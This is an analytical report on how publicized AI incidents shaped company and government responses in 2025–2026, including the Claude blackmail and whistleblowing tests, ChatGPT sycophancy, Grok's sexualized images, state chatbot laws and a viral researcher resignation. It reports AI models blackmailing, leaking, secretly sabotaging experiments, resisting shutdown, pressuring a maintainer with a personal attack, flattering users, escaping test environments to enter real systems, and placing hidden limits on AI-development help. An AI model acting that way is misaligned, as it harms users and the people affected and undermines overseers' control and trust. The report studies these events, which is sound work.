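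Anthropic would most likely have changed its training without the headlines, though perhaps less urgently. Publicity probably had more influence on how the company presented the work. Anthropic chose what it called a "heavily discussed" example for its public explanation, and a less famous fault might have received only a few lines in a system card. The choice also had a technical reason, because the blackmail test differed from most of the training data and so could show whether an improvement was general.

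Anthropic can respond faster to complaints about a product decision than to a test finding such as blackmail. In June 2026, users objected that Claude Fable 5 had hidden limits on helping to develop advanced language models. The company soon decided to make the limits visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". With blackmail, Anthropic first had to work out why a model misbehaved, so its slower response does not show that it took the problem less seriously.

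### How OpenAI, Google and xAI responded

Other companies' models behaved similarly, but Anthropic took most of the criticism for the whistleblowing. Theo got similar results with o4-mini and Grok 3 mini, and Mowshowitz reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper got OpenAI's o3 to report wrongdoing at the same point as Claude. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Willison, who gave various models evidence of fraud and an email tool and found that "they pretty much all will" report it. Yet VentureBeat quoted a critic's post saying that the affair made people "root a bit more" for OpenAI.

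OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page about its tests, at about the time Claude Opus 4 came out. The next widely shared finding was Palisade Research's result about o3 sabotaging a shutdown mechanism, which was posted after the hub launched, so the hub was not a response to it. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reported that result without a reply from OpenAI. This is weak evidence that OpenAI stayed silent, since Goldman may not have asked for comment for a brief newsletter item.

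Google's clearest response was research by its DeepMind laboratory, which investigated shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro and traced it to unclear instructions. Such work can correct an exaggerated story, but it reaches far fewer people than the story did, and a company has an interest in finding a harmless explanation. Theo's result and the June 2025 blackmail study both called for an explanation from xAI, but neither came with one.

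A company that says nothing about a finding may be ignoring it, may be fixing the problem privately, or may not have been asked. In July 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *This is AI out of control* that Anthropic had not replied to its questions about the whistleblowing simulation by the time of publication. But Anthropic had published 14,000 words on the research the week before, so its failure to reply is weak evidence of whether it took the problem seriously.

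### Does backlash punish openness?

Before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that publishing safety standards would put pressure on all developers to improve. In May 2025, she argued that the reaction to the model could instead lead other companies to disclose less. Mowshowitz quotes David Manheim, who compared the situation to only one car company publishing how many people its cars killed or injured. That company would look far more dangerous than its rivals, but it would also have the strongest incentive to reduce the number. A commentator at the technology publisher O'Reilly praised Anthropic's openness and thought most of its competitors would have preferred to say nothing.

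Goldman's two examples of poor disclosure came before this backlash, so it cannot have caused them. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March, and one governance expert called the card "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. These cases show that companies already had other reasons to publish late or not at all.

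Later events do not clearly support the prediction either. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 included tests for deception and sycophancy. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic promised in January 2026 to keep disclosing in its system cards where Claude's behavior departs from what the company intends. California's transparency law has also made it harder for companies to disclose nothing. But these few prominent cases cannot show whether system cards in general now come out later or with less detail. Finding out would require comparing publication delays and reported tests across many companies before and after May 2025. Even then, new laws could hide an effect of backlash by forcing companies to publish what they would otherwise have kept private.

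Anthropic's research reports seem to have become more cautious. Near the start of their 2026 report, Lynch and colleagues state that the events were not real. They also give margins of error, link to the transcripts, and warn that they deliberately searched for failures. The added caution may be a reaction to the retellings of 2025 or to scientific criticism of the earlier work.

Despite this caution, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism retold the findings dramatically. The report had described the person who overruled Atlas only as part of company leadership, but the Bureau found in the transcripts that he was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Bureau's headline said that Claude had disobeyed him, though it included the words "in simulations", which the blackmail headlines of 2025 had not.

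### Are alarming findings a form of marketing?

Some critics think companies benefit from alarming findings. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive to say LLMs are very dangerous", because it presents itself as the company best placed to manage the danger. He added that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, replied that the results still raise a question of accountability, since nobody had instructed Claude to leak anything or coach an employee.

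The objection that disclosure is marketing is hard to reconcile with the claim that backlash punishes openness, because disclosure that drives customers away is poor advertising. In May 2025 the developer Ben Hyak wrote that he would "never give this model access to my computer", and others reacted similarly. But posts on X don't show whether sales fell, and a finding that puts off developers might still impress officials or researchers looking for a job. Both effects could be real, and nobody has published the evidence needed to compare them.

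A company's motive also does not determine whether its finding is true. Outsiders reproduced the whistleblowing behavior in models from several companies, so Anthropic did not invent it. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims that are more flattering and harder to check. Anthropic designed the blackmail test, retrained its models and then announced their perfect scores, so independent testing would be more useful for those scores than for the original, embarrassing result.

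Comparisons with competitors also need care. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while no Claude model did. They had developed the scenario largely by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn against using the results to rank models. In their grading experiment, Claude did much worse than its competitors.

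In June 2025, Anthropic said in a passage quoted by Willison that it knew of no cases in actual use of the misconduct seen in simulations. By 2026 there had been a real incident, which Lynch and colleagues now describe. A volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a change proposed by an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident cannot show how common such behavior is, but it makes the earlier warnings harder to dismiss as advertising.

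## When have viral accounts reached legislators and regulators?

Legislators and regulators often footnote the documents that explain their decisions, so readers can trace where a claim about an AI model came from. In 2025 and 2026 documents about chatbots, officials cite deaths, lawsuits and newspaper investigations far more often than viral screenshots. The April 2025 complaints about ChatGPT's flattery reached them largely through the explanation OpenAI published afterwards. The Claude blackmail tests had little visible effect on the law. Sexualized images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, led to formal investigations within weeks.

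### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under its authority to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. Most of its questions concerned children and teenagers, but it also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement.

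The announcement mentions neither sycophancy nor the April update. Two of the three commissioners who voted for the inquiry gave their reasons separately. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It cites the lawsuit over Raine's death and a New York Times article about it, both from August 26, and newspaper investigations into chatbots' sexual conversations with minors.

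Meador mostly handled this evidence carefully. He wrote "allegedly" when repeating the lawsuit's claims, and he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether or why leading models behaved this way. But he wrote that reports of chatbots amplifying suicidal thoughts had increased, citing two news articles, which cannot establish a trend.

*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) cites investigations by The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Its footnotes also show that Holyoak had encouraged such a study in speeches on April 22 and June 4. She gave the first speech two days before OpenAI began releasing the flattering update, so she cannot have got the idea from the screenshots.

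Raine's death may have affected the timing. Bloomberg reported on September 4 that the FTC was planning a review, according to a footnote in a letter to the agency from Senators Schiff and Padilla (2025). That was nine days after the lawsuit, which is little time to design an inquiry from scratch, so the lawsuit more likely added urgency to a plan that at least one commissioner already supported.

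In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected to publish the inquiry's report "sometime next year", although such studies usually take about five years. He hoped it would give legislators data, because the debate had so far focused on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He also wanted to understand the market before taking companies to court. By the time he spoke, families had already filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman.

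### The attorneys general's letter

On December 9, 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026 to 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, independent audits and procedures for recalling a model (Iowa Attorney General, 2025).

The letter opens with a list of harms, including five fatal cases, hospital stays for psychosis and a poisoning. Its footnotes cite news reports, a court order and a medical case study, but no social media posts.

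The April outcry influenced the letter indirectly. Users' complaints helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the update, and on May 2 the company published an explanation that officials could quote against the industry. The attorneys general define sycophancy partly in OpenAI's words, as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". They also cite the explanation as evidence that rewarding thumbs-up ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

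The rest of the definition closely resembles one in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former federal technology officials wrote for policymakers in July. Both definitions may have drawn on the same earlier research. The brief retold several of the April screenshots, but the officials wrote it in response to a June New York Times article about people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions.

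The attorneys general got the broad point about user ratings right, but several details are wrong or too broad:

- They blame sycophancy on giving too much influence to reinforcement learning from human feedback in general. OpenAI had blamed the balance between its reward signals.
- They ask companies to train everyone who provides such feedback. In OpenAI's case this included ordinary ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and no company could train all of them.
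- They define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead. This covers any factual mistake, not only replies that encourage a user's delusions.
- In the posted copy, the footnotes for seven quoted chatbot replies appear to point two notes too early. One of them credits a chatbot's declaration that it is real to an article about the future of AI.

In a more serious error, the attorneys general present test results as the experiences of real families. Their letter lists ten kinds of disturbing conversation with children "that parents have publicly reported". For eight of the ten, it cites a report by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, whose adult researchers talked to Character.AI's chatbots through accounts registered to children. The results are still troubling, because the company's systems had reason to treat these users as minors.

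The letter does not bind the companies, but it warns that they may already be violating state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. Its clearest influence so far has been on a California bill, although California's attorney general did not sign it.

### From a screenshot to California's chatbot laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, began before the ChatGPT screenshots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee prepared *Companion chatbots* (2025) for a hearing on April 8, more than two weeks before the ChatGPT update. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, attributed the bill mainly to the death of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

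By July 2025, a viral ChatGPT exchange had entered California's legislative record. *Companion chatbots* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and going on a spiritual journey, and that it replied, "I am so proud of you." The committee's staff took the exchange from CNN and used it to argue that sycophancy affected general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

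The analysis is roughly accurate about the update, except that OpenAI withdrew all of it, not "part of" it. It also does not address whether the user had really stopped taking medication or was testing the model, as several people were that weekend. The Georgetown brief quotes a different reply to a similar message, so more than one such screenshot was circulating.

The analysis leaves out more when it describes research. It quotes a chatbot urging a recovering addict named Pedro to take methamphetamine, and says that researchers had "tested a chatbot" with this scenario. The footnote cites a study whose title refers to optimizing language models for user feedback, but the analysis doesn't explain that the researchers had trained the model on simulated approval to see whether it would become manipulative. Without that fact, readers would assume that an ordinary chatbot gave this advice.

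Deaths remained the main argument for the bill. On August 27, the day after the Raine lawsuit was filed, Padilla described Raine's case in a letter to his colleagues, posted by the California State Senate (2025). He added that Setzer's mother had appeared with him twice that year to support the bill.

The law California enacted follows these cases closely. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The July version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging users to spend more time with the chatbot. That provision, the closest to the April complaints, does not appear in the committee's later summary of the law.

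Sycophancy came up again in 2026 in another of Padilla's bills, SB 1119. The June version would require operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defines sycophantic as validating what a user wants "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". OpenAI's April update might have met that part of the definition, because users in the company's A/B test were more likely to return to it daily. To count as excessive, the sycophancy must also be likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. This test closely follows the definition of a manipulative interface in California's privacy law.

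The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of this bill, *Companion chatbots* (2026), uses much better evidence on sycophancy than the 2025 analysis did. It cites a study in *Science* that compared AI replies with human ones and tested how a single sycophantic conversation affected people. It also relies heavily on the attorneys general's letter, listing their 16 requests and marking those the bill would address.

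The committee's analysis reprints the letter's ten conversations with children and calls them "a sampling of reports from parents", repeating the mistake about the test accounts in a second official document. The analysis also reports that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania, but does not mention that this was 0.07% of OpenAI's users at the time, or that the estimate does not show whether ChatGPT contributed to their condition.

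The committee introduces its list of deaths and attacks as cases where people allege that a chatbot contributed. But it then presents its accounts of two of the suicides as fact, citing a press release from the organizations behind the lawsuits. For Raine's last conversation with ChatGPT, it cites an online newsletter that quotes his family's legal complaint.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119 had proposed such limits, with a maximum of one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting.

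### Laws in other states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten also require protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content and discouraging emotional dependence. Flattery of adults, the subject of most of the April screenshots, is not a common theme of the laws. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

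MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) describes how legislators heard directly from bereaved parents. A suicide protocol is an obvious response to their testimony. Some states went further, including New York, whose legislature voted in June 2026 to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

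Connecticut's law forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Under this standard, a test that shows a behavior can occur in a constructed scenario would be relevant evidence, even if the behavior is very rare in use.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of a "moral panic". Ambrose, who works at a technology and innovation think tank, argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills copy age checks and bans that failed on social media. The report favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is partly an argument about remedies, so someone who accepts that chatbots contributed to some deaths could agree with it. The state laws may also be short-lived, since a Senate draft described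 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws.

### The blackmail finding in politics

The Claude blackmail tests are largely absent from these documents. The FTC did not include Anthropic in its inquiry, and the attorneys general's letter to Anthropic does not mention blackmail. The FTC and the attorneys general were concerned with consumer chatbots, so they had little reason to cite a test of an AI agent with access to company email.

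California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most advanced models, deals with this kind of behavior more directly. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a constructed scenario like the blackmail test would therefore not be reportable.

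The law names no study, so its wording does not prove that legislators had the blackmail tests in mind. The exception is sensible either way, because companies would have a reason to run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result as an incident.

New York's legislature defined a safety incident differently in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The definition included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and made no exception for tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

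David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was the best-known official to dismiss the finding. He argued in 2025 that the researchers had revised their prompts repeatedly until the models resorted to blackmail, so the result reflected what the researchers wanted and not what the models would do by themselves. Sacks was right that the scenario had been built to produce blackmail, which is a good reason not to base a law on the 84% figure. But that design does not explain why models from several companies chose blackmail despite their training to avoid harm.

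Officials reacted differently when an AI agent caused trouble outside a test. In July 2026, news organizations reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On August 4, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure. Their letter, posted by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

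### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, X, xAI's social network, made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Unlike the blackmail tests, these requests produced images of real people, and some of those people found the images and complained.

Three organizations and one researcher tried to count the images. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined images from the first week. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked Grok's posts for one day. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, later published estimates for longer periods.

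| Source | Period | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | About 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
| The New York Times | 9 days from December 31 | Some 4.4 million posted images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
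| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children |

The last two totals differ partly because the Times counted only women, while CCDH counted everyone. CCDH's figure for children is based on only 101 images in its sample, so the true number could be about a fifth higher or lower from sampling error alone, and judging age from a picture adds more error. CCDH did not examine users' requests, so it could not determine how many images were made by altering real people's photographs without their consent.

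The numbers spread mostly as rates. Oh's "6,700 an hour" described a single day near the peak, but a headline could make it sound like a constant rate. CCDH itself converted its totals into 190 sexualized images a minute and one sexualized image of a child every 41 seconds. These are correct averages for 11 days, most of which came before xAI restricted the feature.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, on January 9. On January 14 it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for subscribers or anyone else. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Reporters at Reuters were still able to get sexualized images of real people from Grok weeks later.

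Regulators began acting before the Times and CCDH published the largest estimates on January 22. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. It referred to reports of undressed images of people and sexualized images of children, and did not rely on any count. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on January 8 and opened its own investigation on January 26. The large totals could have affected that decision, but the Commission was already gathering evidence before they were published.

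Both regulators could use laws already in force. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of new features before introducing them. Opening these investigations did not mean that X had broken either law.

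In Britain, Ofcom could investigate X as a social network. But it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because of the way the act applies to chatbots, even though users could make the same kind of image there with the same model.

### What made officials act quickly?

Officials generally acted faster when someone had documented harm to an identifiable victim. The intervals below show the order of events, which does not by itself prove that one caused another.

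| Event | Official step that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins withdrawing the flattering update, April 28, 2025 | Attorneys general's letter, December 9 | Over 7 months |
| Lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, August 26, 2025 | FTC orders to seven companies, September 11 | 16 days |
| Ofcom contacts X about Grok's images, January 5, 2026 | Formal Ofcom investigation, January 12 | 7 days |
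| Reuters article on OpenAI's escaped agent, July 24, 2026 | Attorneys general's letter, August 4 | 11 days |

Existing law made quick action possible but explains only part of the difference. The consumer protection laws that the attorneys general invoked in December already applied in April, when millions of people were using the flattering version of ChatGPT. By December, there was new evidence of harm, as reporters and families had described deaths and psychotic episodes in detail. More press coverage and pressure from parents probably contributed too, but these cannot be separated from the deaths.

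New laws took much longer. Setzer died in 2024, but most state laws on companion chatbots will not take effect until 2027. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill in April 2026 to keep minors off companion chatbots, but members acknowledged that final passage would be difficult, according to MLex. A Senate committee later advanced four more child-safety proposals, which conflict with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

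Officials who rely on identifiable victims may overlook harm that is widespread but hard to attribute. Nobody could name a person whom the April update had clearly injured, although it reached far more people than any companion chatbot. Older adults also received less attention than children until Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote to the FTC about them in February. Their letter, too, cited an identifiable victim, a retiree who died after a Meta chatbot invited him to New York.

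## What did the September 2026 resignation post change?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post was an insider's warning and reported no new findings about model behavior. It drew more than 100 million views in about a day, making it the largest test so far of whether a post's reach affects policy.

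The post probably added urgency to a debate that other events had started. Senators and company leaders reacted within days, but three senators were already working on the main Senate bill when Coxon posted, and they had not introduced it by late October. The White House chose voluntary commitments.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

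He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Colleagues can confirm that they believe this, but that doesn't show it is correct.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. This weakens the suspicion that he was promoting the company, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. The word "whistleblower" in the headline is therefore misleading, because Coxon did not disclose any wrongdoing.

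On September 9, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track to". His figure covers ten years, so it does not support Coxon's earlier date. It is also a personal estimate, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

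Some retellings altered these facts. Fortune ran an Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), under a headline that put Coxon at Anthropic for three years, although the article counted his time at both companies in the three years. Huamani also wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X's figure is a count of views, not people.

### The first three weeks

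| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation. |
| September 9 | Hubinger agrees with him. The post passes 115 million views. OpenAI urges Congress to pass national safety requirements. |
| September 10 | Semafor reports that three senators may introduce a safety bill the following week. |
| September 14 | AI-related stocks fall worldwide after company leaders call for slower development. President Trump says existing powers are adequate. |
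| September 16 | A coalition of advocacy groups asks the Senate for binding standards. |
| September 25 | The post has 173 million views. |
| September 29 | Semafor reports that the Senate talks have stalled. Trump and AI companies sign a voluntary accord. |

Politicians from both US parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, proposed certifying new models and creating a federal agency for AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no comparable political response to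 earlier warnings from AI researchers.

After Coxon's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced models, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Investors noticed that the heads of rival companies were now endorsing much the same idea at the same time.

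Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that the importance people attached to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. This is the most direct evidence that the episode reached people who don't follow AI news. But the poll can't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the weeks of press coverage and executives' statements that followed it.

### Did the post produce the Senate bill?

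The bill came from negotiations between Cruz, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. It has no sponsors yet because no one has introduced it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) nevertheless called Cruz a co-sponsor four days after the post, and credited Coxon with bringing the three senators together.

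Senate offices had started work on the bill before Coxon posted. Gold (2026) broke the story on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. She described the bill as "in-the-works", and AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on a draft. Senate offices are unlikely to have agreed on a subject, written a text and sent it out for comment in the two days between the post and the story. Cruz also described the bill as dealing with catastrophic "biological or nuclear threats", whereas Coxon had warned mainly about companies racing to build AI that improves itself.

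*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites Semafor's sources for the claim that the resignation "motivated largely" the senators' bill. Gold had written only that the warnings jolted some lawmakers awake. Gold's wording supports an effect on urgency, and Klobuchar said it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait". LaCasse instead makes a claim about the bill's origin, the kind of causal overstatement that Sumner and colleagues counted in health news.

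The senators have not published the text, so its contents are known only from people involved in the talks. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that the draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test models. Negotiators were debating whether the government could go to federal court to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and whether to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

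Momentum soon faded. On September 14, Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Two days later, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for action before the November midterms was "essentially shut". By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that no committee would take up the bill before the election. Cruz told Semafor that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

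In late October, the three senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* attributes this to sources who spoke to Punchbowl News. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If the account is right, Anthropic, one of the two companies Coxon had accused of racing, wanted more disclosure than the draft required but opposed one of the stronger ways to stop a company.

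Seven weeks after the most widely seen warning about AI, the Senate had no bill, though its draft was probably further along than it would have been without the warning.

### Where the White House Accord came from

On September 29, three weeks after the post, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the Accord as voluntary commitments and explains that the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence" (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Six companies have since accepted deadlines for hiring outside auditors.

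The timing means the post could have had an influence, but Trump plainly did not accept Coxon's argument. That month he dismissed fears of AI "taking over the World" as "a HOAX", in a post quoted by Johnston. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its supporters have funded much of the research on AI risk.

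The administration had also been dealing directly with AI companies for months. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In August it shared the outline of a voluntary framework for reviewing new models with a few technology companies, according to LaCasse. The coalition of advocacy groups mentioned "recent voluntary commitments to transparency by leading AI labs" in its September 16 letter to the Senate, almost two weeks before the signing (ARI, 2026).

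The Accord therefore continued an approach that the White House had chosen before Coxon resigned. The uproar may explain why Trump held a signing in September, since an agreement with the companies let him respond to public concern without the new law he opposed. This explanation is inferred from the sequence of events, and confirming it would require records of the negotiations or testimony from participants.

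After the ceremony, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October and commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also began work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### Why earlier resignations had less effect

Other researchers had left AI companies with public warnings, and two of their posts offer a direct comparison:

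| Author and company left | Date | Central complaint | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 115 million by the next day |

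Seniority does not explain the difference. Lichtenberg points out that more senior and better-known people had given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

The sentence Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post is about one company's priorities, although he calls the post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Coxon wrote that everyone might die within a few years and that the people responsible knew it, which is more alarming and much easier to repeat. Hubinger, a serving colleague in charge of the relevant research, publicly agreed with him the next day. Luck may also have helped, because early sharing by a few prominent accounts can determine whether a post spreads.

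These three posts cannot show how much reach matters by itself. Many events between February and September could have made users more likely to share a warning and senators more likely to act on one. Views and political responses would then have risen together even if the senators had ignored the view count.

The July employee letter makes a better comparison because it came only two months earlier. Far more people signed it, many of them more senior than Coxon, and they asked the government for something specific. Yet by Lichtenberg's account, it produced no political response on this scale. This suggests that the attention Coxon attracted contributed to the response. The comparison is still imperfect, because more incidents came to light over the summer and the post appeared just before Congress returned to Washington.

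### What else was pushing officials to act?

The incidents themselves are the strongest alternative explanation. That summer, within about a week of OpenAI's announcement that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also escaped from tests and entered real systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The employee letter followed the first reports of the incidents, and attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, a month before Coxon resigned.

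Officials also continued to cite the incidents after his post. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and told him that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate. The September 16 coalition, which included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblower accounts as reasons for the Senate to act. Investigators have much more to work with after an incident, when they can request logs and examine decisions, than after a resignation post, though a post can persuade people that the incidents are part of a larger problem.

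OpenAI's lobbying also mattered. On September 9, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a call for mandatory national requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices the same day. Lehane cited the capabilities of new models as the reason. He also wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now", so OpenAI evidently saw an opportunity in that week's attention. The company also had a commercial interest, since a single federal standard could spare it from following different rules in each state.

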